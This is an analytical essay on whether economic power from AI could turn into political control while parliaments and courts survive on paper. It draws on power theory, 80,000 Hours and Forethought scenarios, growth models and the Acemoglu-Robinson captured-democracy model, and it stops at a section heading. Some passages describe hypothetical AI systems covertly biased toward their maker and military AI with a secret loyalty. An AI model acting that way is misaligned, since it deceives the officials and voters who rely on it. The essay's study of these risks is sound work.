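# Could economic power from AI become political control while institutions stay formally intact?

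## What would it mean for institutions to survive on paper but lose real power?

Constitutions and statutes give parliaments, courts and voters the right to make certain decisions. Putting those decisions into effect also requires things such as money, competent officials and the cooperation of the people and companies concerned. *De jure* power is assigned by legal rules, for example through a vote, a seat in parliament or a court's jurisdiction. *De facto* power comes from wealth, weapons, organisation or being hard to replace. A legislature can keep all its legal powers and still lose the ability to use them against a particular opponent. The gap between formal and real power is the difference between what an institution may lawfully decide and what it can actually decide and enforce.

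A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and some researchers expect those systems to take over much of the work people are now paid to do. If the income from that work went to one company or small group, that company or group could become a *dominant actor*, with far more economic resources than any rival in the society. Such an actor might control political decisions without abolishing elections, courts or parliaments. Others think this is unlikely, since states make the law and command the police and the army.

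### A merger that a parliament tries to block

In an invented country, the two largest AI companies, Alder and Birch, announce a merger. Together they own most of the country's compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) and pay a fifth of its taxes. Alder's software also pays out the country's pensions. Many members of parliament think the merged company would be too strong, and nobody disputes parliament's right to forbid the merger. Forbidding it would be an *adverse decision*: a lawful public decision that the dominant actor opposes and that would substantially harm its interests. To matter, the decision has to reach the agenda, be adopted, take effect and last. These are the stages of the four-stage test, and the ban can fail at any of them.

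A bill may never reach the agenda. The likely sponsor, a committee chair, knows that Alder is choosing sites for three new data centres and that her party's leaders want one of them. Nobody from Alder has called her, but she guesses how the leaders would react, decides that a bill would fail, and spends the session on something else.

Suppose she introduces the bill anyway. Alder announces that without the merger it would build its next data centres abroad, which any company is free to do. The finance ministry forecasts a fall in tax revenue, and the forecast may well be right. The bill fails by eleven votes after a full debate and an honest count.

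Or the bill passes but is weakly enforced. The competition authority has sixty people for the case, while Alder has several hundred lawyers and appeals wherever the law allows. Alder and Birch also sign a long-term contract to share data centres and models. This gives them most of what they wanted from the merger, and the act's definition of a merger does not cover it. The minister could issue a wider order but, with the pensions contract up for renewal in the spring, lets the matter rest.

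In the last version, the ban works for two years. Growth slows, for reasons economists dispute. Alder pays for advertising that blames the ban, and a newly elected parliament repeals it by an ordinary majority.

Nobody in these stories takes a bribe, forges a ballot or disobeys a court. Each story alone could also come from a healthy democracy. Bills often fail in committee, and a parliament that hears a forecast and decides to keep the investment has made a choice, perhaps a wise one. The worrying case is a country where many kinds of decisions against those with economic power keep failing at one stage or another, however large the majority behind them. The test is whether a determined parliament could have blocked the merger and kept it blocked.

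A decision must pass all four stages to take full and lasting effect, which favours whoever wants nothing to happen. If a decision against the dominant actor has an independent 70 per cent chance of passing each stage, it passes all four only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Because ordinary legislation can also fail along the way, the fair comparison is with equally popular decisions that the dominant actor does not care about.

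### Power over decisions, agendas and wants

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will in a social relationship even against resistance, whatever the basis of that probability. On this definition, power comes in degrees, and both a parliamentary seat and a data centre can be sources of it.

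Economists draw a similar distinction within firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information, and it shifts towards subordinates when, among other things, superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. A manager with forty decisions to make by Friday will mostly approve what better-informed staff propose. Some gap between formal and real authority is normal and even useful, because subordinates with real authority show more initiative, though the superior loses some control. A parliament that usually follows expert advice on chip standards has not lost anything important, provided it can still refuse. In politics, a group can also widen the gap deliberately. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*,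 Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model how a reform that takes de jure power from an elite gives that elite a reason to build up de facto power, sometimes until the country becomes a *captured democracy*, where democracy survives but adopts the policies that a rich minority wants.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed to find out who holds real power by looking at decisions and counting who got their way. His study of New Haven, published in 1961, covered urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each decision, Dahl recorded who had started the proposal that won, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. Different people won in different fields, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes the standard Dahl had set for anyone who claims to have found a ruling elite. There must be key decisions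 on which the elite's preferences run against those of other groups, and the elite must "regularly prevail" on them. By that standard, Alder's victory over one merger bill is very little evidence of a ruling elite.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that counting decisions misses the matters that never come up for decision. They used the term nondecision-making for the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In one of their examples, school administrators in a small town had real grievances but prudently kept quiet because they knew the outlook of the town's leaders and its custom of settling everything by unanimous vote. The committee chair with her merger bill was in much the same position. In a later book, which Lukes quotes, Bachrach and Baratz listed the points at which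 a demand can be stopped: before anyone voices it, before it reaches decision-makers, or during implementation. The four-stage test closely follows that list. A legislature confined to harmless questions could still look lively. As Baumgartner puts their point in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, there could be an appearance of democratic debate inside an elitist structure.

The obvious difficulty is that nobody can observe something that did not happen. The political scientist Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many non-events, and asked who should decide which ones are significant. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not make a demand that a theory says they should make, the theory may be wrong. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz did not distinguish covert control by somebody from a general bias in the system.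 In the merger case, if the chair drops her bill because the whole country prizes growth and would not object to a merger of two breweries either, her silence is not evidence of Alder's power.

Lukes replies that the difficulty of proving an exercise of power is no reason to conclude that none took place. Showing that power was exercised requires evidence that people would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism that explains why they did not. Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. The neighbouring Indiana cities of Gary and East Chicago had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against the pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. US Steel hardly fought. Its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing,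 and one campaigner thought that an open fight might have achieved something. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the political agenda.

Comparing Gary with East Chicago cannot settle the matter, especially since Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not. Crenson therefore compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that pollution tended to make little headway as a political issue where industry had a reputation for power. This is decent evidence that a company can keep an issue off the political agenda without taking any action. The evidence covers only local government, though, and Gary finally acted on pollution largely because the state or federal government threatened to intervene. A national parliament facing a dominant AI company has no higher government that could intervene in this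 way.

Lukes himself added a third kind of power, over what people want. A company that shapes its neighbours' desires, or leads them to see their situation as natural, never faces a demand that it would have to suppress. The four-stage test misses this kind of power. If voters come to favour the merger because the AI assistants they consult every day, built by Alder, speak well of it, then nobody proposes an adverse decision and the test detects no failure. But the claim that a company has shaped people's desires in this way is easy to make and hard to refute. Polsby complained that an analyst who may assign "real" interests to people who deny having them can never be proved wrong. Lukes insists that such claims rest on hypotheses open to evidence, but accepts that any judgement about interests involves values.

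Lukes later admitted that the original argument was wrong to define power as affecting people contrary to their interests. Lukes now holds that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use or may use to benefit others. Even if Alder were generous and public-spirited, parliament could still be unable to overrule it.

### The AI version of the question

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought wrote for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI might produce this outcome on a national or global scale. In one of its routes to concentrated power, an AI company or a country grows richer than the rest of the world combined. Hadshar argues that today's institutions might then continue but be unable to enact important decisions that the dominant company or country disliked. Wealth on that scale is a very extreme condition,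 and 80,000 Hours calls the profile's economic routes "quite speculative". The profile leaves open whether a much smaller fortune would be enough to defeat a single government.

The profile also describes a merger, on which the Alder case draws. In an invented future, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox that would give one company control of 60 per cent of the compute behind US AI systems. Economic models from a government council predict that China will overtake the United States and that the economy will collapse, and the proposal "dies quietly". But the council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and are covertly biased towards Apex. Alder has no such hidden influence, only money and customers who need it, so its case is a harder test of whether economic power alone can produce political control.

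In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but a handful of people settle foreign policy and investment. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates are people those companies approve of. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and do not much mind the arrangement. Hadshar presents this as one end of a spectrum. In milder versions, a fairly broad set of organisations holds power, but elections still do little to decide what happens next. Hadshar thinks some companies already have a lot of influence, though within the historical range, and would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving.

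80,000 Hours gives several reasons to expect a milder loss of institutional power, or none at all: AI may turn out less powerful than its builders hope, developers may all fail to keep a large lead, and existing regulation may be enough to spread the gains. Voters, journalists and most of today's powerful people also stand to lose, and will resist if they can tell what is happening.

### Lobbying, coups and backsliding

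Companies lobby everywhere, and often win. Bachrach and Baratz's categories help distinguish ordinary lobbying from institutions losing real power. Suppose four members of parliament vote against the merger bill. The first has heard Alder's arguments and finds them sound, which Bachrach and Baratz call authority. The second admires Alder's founders and follows their lead, which is influence. The third complies because she fears losing the data centre in her district, which is power. The fourth has relied on a briefing whose slant he could not see, which is manipulation. Bachrach and Baratz class manipulation with force because the victim never gets to choose. Ordinary lobbying relies mostly on argument and admiration, with some fear mixed in. Bachrach and Baratz concede that the line between influence and power is hard to draw, and that the person who gives way may not know his own reasons.

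A clearer mark of ordinary lobbying is that the lobbyist can lose. A determined majority can override it, and the override holds. But counting wins and losses can mislead. Bachrach and Baratz note that a president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will have a high success rate but little power over it. Likewise, Alder may win every time because it asks only for what parliament would have granted anyway. The count can also understate Alder's power, because a parliament that passes every bill it debates may be debating only the bills Alder will tolerate.

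A coup is a different route, which uses force or the threat of force to replace the people in office or free them from the law. 80,000 Hours treats AI-enabled power grabs separately from economic forces, and its examples include military AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person. An elected government that packs its courts or strips them of jurisdiction also takes a different route, because it changes de jure power, and a critic can point to the altered statute. In the merger case, the statutes stay the same and the government is among the losers. These routes can combine. For example, a dominant actor might finance a party that then dismantles the courts. Hadshar worries most about combinations.

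The gap between formal and real power is a matter of degree, and it can vary in several ways. Bachrach and Baratz measure power by its scope (the range of matters it covers), its weight (how strongly it affects them) and its domain (how many people it reaches). A traffic policeman has power over a citizen as a motorist but hardly any beyond that. Similarly, Alder might get its way on competition law, electricity prices and data-centre permits but have no say over schools or criminal justice. A single defeat or victory for parliament can't show whether such a gap exists, so any measure of it needs to cover many decisions.

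*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines an outcome far along this scale. The definition has three parts. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs slightly change Weber's definition of power to the ability to secure favoured outcomes, *including* over resistance, so that it also covers Lukes's cases where no one resists.

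Entrenchment is the hardest condition to meet. Stead and Hobbs think it could happen if a society cannot function without the dominant actor's AI systems, if automation leaves people with no labour to withhold, or if no rival can catch up. By their standard, a country could lose control of its competition law and its taxes on AI for ten years without this counting as extreme concentration, as long as a determined majority could eventually take that control back.

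## How much economic power could AI give one company or group?

### The companies today

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, took in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year at the same rate. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its annualised revenue (usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve) at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts world GDP at about $110 trillion, so the two companies' combined annual revenue is about a thousandth of world output. It is also roughly 2 per cent of what the US federal government collects each year, which is a little over $5 trillion.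 Even these small percentages overstate the companies' economic size, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value that each producer adds.

For now, AI companies pass on much of their customers' money to the companies that make chips and run data centres. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and it has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. To recoup such spending, it will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

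Those markets are also more concentrated. Nvidia dominates the world market for advanced chips (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI's Economic Winners*, 2026). Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. Goldstein and Salib, who think the market for AI models is competitive, agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, although AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia.

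Stock market values are much larger than revenues because investors pay for profits they expect later. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, compared with $3.6 trillion for Nvidia and $5.1 trillion for Apple, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A company cannot spend its market value, but it can sell new shares, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion that way.

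A small group can also control far more than it owns. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A single special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes, although a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which variously compete with Anthropic and supply it, also bought shares, so one company cannot always be clearly separated from a group of companies.

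### From workers to owners, or from rivals to a leader

No AI company is a dominant actor by these measures. That could change if AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital in general, or if one developer pulls ahead of all the others.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that it fell in the United States from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. But in the eleven other industrialised countries studied, it rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021.

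Wages can rise while the labour share falls. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If automation raises output per worker from 100 to 150 while the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, the average wage rises from 60 to 75. The owners' income per worker rises faster, from 40 to 75. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their argument assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because powerful companies are overcharging, wages fall too. The estimate also comes from decades when people still had to work alongside machines, so it is a weak guide to an economy where AI could do nearly all the work.

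But the owners include pension savers, landlords and the shareholders of thousands of companies, many of which want different things from government. Autor and Kausik warn that concentrated ownership of capital could threaten democratic stability, but a large class of wealthy owners is not a single dominant actor. To become one, Alder would have to collect a large part of the income itself and stop rivals from competing it away. Alder could also become dominant while the labour share stayed the same, if its profits came at the expense of other companies.

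### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson describes the most extreme version of one developer pulling ahead. He starts with countries, and asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone.

If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's today and both grow at the same constant rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson argues that AI could break this pattern once AI systems and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to build still more. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

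A simple equation describes the idea:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time in years, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is k times the current size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. With k = 0.001, an economy of size 60 starts out growing at 6 per cent a year and an economy of size 40 at 4 per cent.

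| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after 16.7 years. That is impossible, so the equation can apply only for a limited period, before land, energy or materials run short. In this example, the leader passes 99 per cent of total output only in about the last month before the 16.7-year mark, when its output doubles about every two weeks. Davidson thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks. If growth levels off well before reaching that speed, the same head start produces a large lead but falls far short of total dominance.

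Davidson first considers the difficulty posed by trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as one economy, and the United States makes up about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States under the same equation. Starting from 25 for the United States and 75 for the rest, the two sides would reach 33 and 300 after ten years. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks this is plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies are already above half.

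No country makes everything it needs, however. A country that cut off trade would have to rebuild whole industries, such as the one that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Davidson replies that if every country lost two thirds of its output, the leading country would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and could recover quickly in a fast-growing economy. It could also cut ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms. This reply depends on every country suffering about equal damage. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Nvidia relies heavily on China for critical minerals and other inputs. A country that controls one irreplaceable input might hurt the leading country much more than it hurt itself.

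Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. Others can copy what the leader has to invent. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, its published results made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of one that is for sale, or take a robot apart to learn how it works. American companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are there. For example, an American AI system might direct workers building robots in a German factory, which would leave Germany with the robots. Stopping this spread would take a large and costly government effort. Davidson can imagine such an effort by a group that had seized power in a coup, or by a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, but is unsure whether either would succeed.

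Davidson arguably worries too much about copying. If AI made research in the leading country a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere who worked at human speed would be copying products that were already obsolete. This argument is strong if only the leader has very capable AI, but much weaker if followers can buy or build systems nearly as good, since those would speed up copying too.

Davidson's last objection is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for forming another within it. Suppose 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson finds two replies convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

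### Could one company do it?

A company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. That would give it control of almost all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. But it would still need factories, machines and robots, and would have to build them before a rival caught up.

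The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months to expand. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion (2⁹ = 512), more than everyone else combined. But Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year after human-level AI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take between eight and nine years to pass $400 trillion, which would give rivals time to catch up.

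Davidson later revised this part of the argument, saying that the relevant moment comes after a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, rather than when AI first reaches human level. More capable AI could design faster-growing industries, so Davidson now finds it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world. Overall, the essay describes the company route as "plausible" but "unlikely".

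The assumption that the company can keep its government from intervening throughout matters more for political control than the doubling time does. The government would have strong national security reasons to act. Davidson imagines the company lobbying fiercely, fighting antitrust cases in court and making the government over-reliant on its services. So the company must already have considerable political influence before it becomes economically dominant, or the government could end the process by breaking it up partway through.

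### Do early leads last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting one. It models two rival economies, not two companies, and assumes AI that can fully replace human labour. It tracks how far the leader is ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware.

Some forces close these gaps, such as copying, and the leader running out of new uses for its AI. Others widen them. Using AI widely generates data and experience that improve it, and better AI in turn attracts more use. When hardware is plentiful and no intelligence explosion is under way, the lead grows if

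βρ > λₓλ_z

β measures how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ how strongly better technology increases use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would otherwise change. Both are negative when the gaps tend to close, so their product is positive. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.9, it is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing, even though rivals are copying the technology all the while.

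Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In 20 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the scenario, the two economies converged. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's after twenty years. In the rest, the economies diverged more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged.

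These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as forecasts. They depend heavily on how often the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion, which in the model means that a technological lead feeds its own growth (a positive λₓ). Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of all simulations assumed an explosion from the outset. Among those that reached a hundredfold gap, the share was 96 per cent. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect convergence much more often than the simulations produced it. In nearly all of the remaining 4 per cent, the leader reinvested its extra income in hardware. This suggests that a rich leader could stay ahead without an explosion, though its lead would grow more slowly and others would have more time to respond.

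### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Within one country, a lead might last because the market has room for only one supplier. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Training a model is very expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. More users also provide more data for improving the next model.

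Goldstein and Salib dispute both parts of this argument. A high fixed cost creates a monopoly only if it is high compared with the size of the market. On their rough figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run could bring in more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for several companies. User data also matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. And customers may want more than one product if one model is better at mathematics and another at writing code.

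Goldstein and Salib's main evidence is how little it costs competitors to catch up. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a considerably better model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months, so matching a $100 million model two years later would cost about $12.5 million. They put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about six months behind the best. Barnett (2026) also finds that large AI platforms face significant competition, and sees little basis for antitrust action yet.

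Events in 2026 mostly support them. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic took in $4.6 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, ahead of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI reported for September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The companies count revenue differently, and an adjustment meant to make OpenAI's figure more comparable raised it to nearly $70 billion, so it is unclear which was ahead. Either way, OpenAI's large lead lasted less than a year. Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports that OpenAI has cut some prices to compete with cheaper alternatives, and the company also faces a growing number of Chinese rivals.

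This is good evidence against a monopoly in AI models now, but weaker evidence against Davidson's scenario, because a six-month lag matters more when progress is faster. If AI research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The lag is also measured between released models, and a company trying to outgrow everyone else might keep its best model for itself. Competition among AI developers also doesn't prevent concentration elsewhere in the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib accept that a chip maker, for example, could end up with the profits.

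Goldstein and Salib's scenario shows how large a company could become without a monopoly. The world economy grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of it, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1 per cent, similar to those of grocery stores, so each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google's profit today. Most of the gains go to other people, but Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as "immensely powerful".

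### How much would be enough in one country?

Davidson argues that a country could outgrow the others once it reached half of world output, and Sytsma chose a hundredfold gap as a convenient benchmark for extreme divergence. Neither chose a threshold with politics in mind, and Sytsma explicitly leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political dominance. A company would presumably need far less than either threshold to defeat one government's merger ban.

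The United States produces about $27 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of world output. At the 2019 labour share, about $16 trillion of that would go to workers. A company that replaced a third of this work and charged as much as the workers had earned would take in about as much as the federal government. With a profit margin of 1 per cent, it would have about $50 billion a year left over, and with a margin of 30 per cent, about $1.6 trillion. The lower margin would leave it much less to spend on politics, but the country might find it just as hard to do without.

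The necessary scale also depends on the size of the country. Some AI companies already have more revenue than a state that collects $50 billion a year. But they earn it around the world and may have little at stake in any one small country. When Gary, Indiana, put off acting against US Steel's smoke, the company made up most of the city's economy, though only a small part of the country's.

Rivalry between companies also matters. If Alder and Birch were the same size and bitter rivals, parliament could count on one of them to support almost any measure that hurt the other. But a tax on all AI companies would hurt both, so parliament would face their combined resources.

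## Can a rich minority cancel the power that votes give the majority?

Far more voters would gain than lose from a tax on AI companies. The companies could still defeat the tax if their money bought enough influence to make up for the votes they lack. In a 2006 working paper, published as a journal article in 2008, Acemoglu and Robinson built a mathematical model of when a rich minority would choose to buy that much influence. The minority are landowners and the majority are workers. Acemoglu and Robinson wanted to explain why plantation economies in the American South and much of Latin America kept relying on cheap, repressed labour long after slavery had ended and voting had spread.

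### The advantage of being few

Suppose a law would move $1 billion a year from ten landowners to 10 million workers. Each worker would gain $100 and each landowner would lose $100 million. A worker who takes a week off to campaign gives up more in wages than the law would bring her, and her week makes almost no difference to the result, so each worker does better to leave the campaigning to others. A landowner who spends $5 million on lobbyists to stop the law may save more than he spends, even if the other nine spend nothing.

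This is the collective action problem, in which people have little reason to pay for something that benefits their whole group. Acemoglu and Robinson follow the political theorist Gaetano Mosca and the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that small groups solve it more easily. In the model, only landowners can choose to buy political power. They still have a mild form of the problem, because each of the ten gets only a tenth of the benefit of his own spending and so spends less than the other nine would like.

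### How the contest works

In every period, which might be one parliamentary term, each of M landowners spends an amount θ on de facto power. The money can go on lobbying, bribes, control of a political party or armed gangs. The landowners' power is

φ × total spending

where φ is the amount of power that one unit of money buys. The citizens' power is

ω + η in a democracy, and ω otherwise.

ω is the citizens' own de facto strength, such as their ability to organise a mass protest. It rises and falls unpredictably, and the landowners have to commit their money before they know it. η is the bonus that citizens get from having the vote, which is their de jure power.

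Whichever side is stronger then sets the labour rules for this period and the political regime for the next. Landowners choose a nondemocratic regime and rules that hold wages down, while citizens choose democracy and a competitive labour market.

A landowner keeps spending until one more unit of money brings just one unit of expected benefit. The expected benefit is the prize for winning multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. The prize consists of the extra income from cheap labour, plus the money a landowner saves in future if he does not have to compete with voters. Neither part depends on whether the country is a democracy today. Since φ is also the same in both regimes, the last unit of money must raise the chance of winning by the same amount in both. Given the model's assumptions about how ω varies, that happens only if

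φMθ(D) − η = φMθ(N)

where D stands for democracy and N for nondemocracy. Rearranging gives

θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φM)

Each side of the first equation is the level that ω must exceed for the citizens to win. This level is the same with and without democracy, so the landowners' chance of winning, p, is also the same: p(D) = p(N). Acemoglu and Robinson call this *invariance*.

If η = 5, φ = 1 and M = 10, and each landowner spends 1 without democracy, then each spends 5/(1 × 10) = 0.5 more in a democracy, for a total of 1.5.

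| | No democracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per landowner | 1 | 1.5 |
| Landowners' total power | 10 | 15 |
| Citizens' bonus from votes | 0 | 5 |
| Citizens win if ω is above | 10 | 10 |

Under democracy, the landowners together spend an extra 5 per period to cancel the power that votes give the citizens, and they win exactly as often as before.

If the landowners win 80 per cent of the time, the citizens still have a 67 per cent chance of winning at least once in five periods (1 − 0.8⁵). But they face the same odds each period, so a victory survives one further period only 20 per cent of the time, and two further periods 4 per cent. In terms of the four-stage test, parliament would adopt decisions against the landowners fairly often, but few would last.

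Invariance would be hard to recognise from policies alone. If democracies and dictatorships had similar policies, the rich might be cancelling the power of votes, but the two kinds of regime might also differ little in de jure power to begin with. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite, give the second explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence on how much the rich spend to gain political power. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, that spending should rise when a country becomes democratic.

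### When votes do make a difference

Acemoglu and Robinson describe exact cancellation, in which the rich fully offset the power that votes give the majority, as a special case. It requires that votes add a fixed amount to the citizens' power, that the tenth million spent on politics buys as much power as the first, and that money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. In the abstract of the published article, they therefore allow that the rich may offset a loss of de jure power partly or fully.

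The last of these assumptions is the easiest to doubt. A democracy may stop landowners from hiring gunmen or buying politicians, so that each unit of money buys less power there. The landowners then win less often in a democracy than outside one. How much less depends on how the citizens' strength varies. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution, in which large surges are steadily rarer than small ones, and let s be the average size of a surge above the citizens' weakest state. The landowners' spending rule then gives a simple formula:

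citizens' chance of winning = s / (φ × prize per landowner)

With s = 10, φ = 1 and a prize of 50, the citizens win 20 per cent of the time. If democracy halves φ, they win 40 per cent of the time in a democracy. Democracy also partly sustains itself, because the winners choose the next regime. A democracy has a 40 per cent chance of lasting another period, while a dictatorship has a 20 per cent chance of becoming democratic.

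Laws that are slow to undo have a similar effect. If landowners who regain power need a full period to undo the citizens' laws, they gain less at first from winning, so they win less often in a democracy. But landowners who still rule without democracy will spend more to prevent it.

A bigger bonus from votes can backfire for the same reason. As η rises, democracy costs the landowners more, so they spend more to avoid it and win more often. A large enough bonus can reverse this. Suppose ω never falls below −6 and η is 7. The citizens' power in a democracy then never falls below 1, and the landowners could win without spending only if it were negative. A landowner who spends a little on his own achieves nothing, so all of them may stop spending, and democracy becomes permanent. But with the same numbers, each landowner may also find it worthwhile to spend heavily if he expects the others to,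 so the survival of a strong democracy can depend on what the landowners expect of one another.

### Captured democracy

So far, the winners could change the political regime as easily as the labour rules. Abolishing elections is usually harder than changing an economic policy, so Acemoglu and Robinson require an extra margin of power, ξ, for a change of regime. Suppose ξ is 6, the landowners' power is 15 and the citizens' power, including their votes, is 13. The landowners can set the labour rules, but they would need 19 (13 + 6) to end democracy, so parliament continues to sit while wages stay low. The citizens still support democracy because they value it for other reasons, such as ideology.

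In this version the landowners get the labour rules they want *more* often in a democracy than in a dictatorship. In a democracy, their spending might win the vote on wages and might also bring democracy down. They spend so much for these two reasons that they more than cancel the citizens' votes, and they often win on wages even when democracy survives. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that this paradox depends on how ω varies. If small surges of citizen strength are not always more common than large ones, the landowners may win no more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship.

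The paradox also needs an elite with some hope of ending democracy, and the companies in the AI scenario may have no such hope or may not want to end it. If ξ were so large that nobody could ever change the regime, the second purpose would disappear and the equations would give p(D) = p(N) again. So a dominant actor's wish to win on policy would be enough to cancel the voters' advantage, even if it had no ambition to abolish elections, provided that money bought as much power in a democracy as elsewhere.

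### The American South

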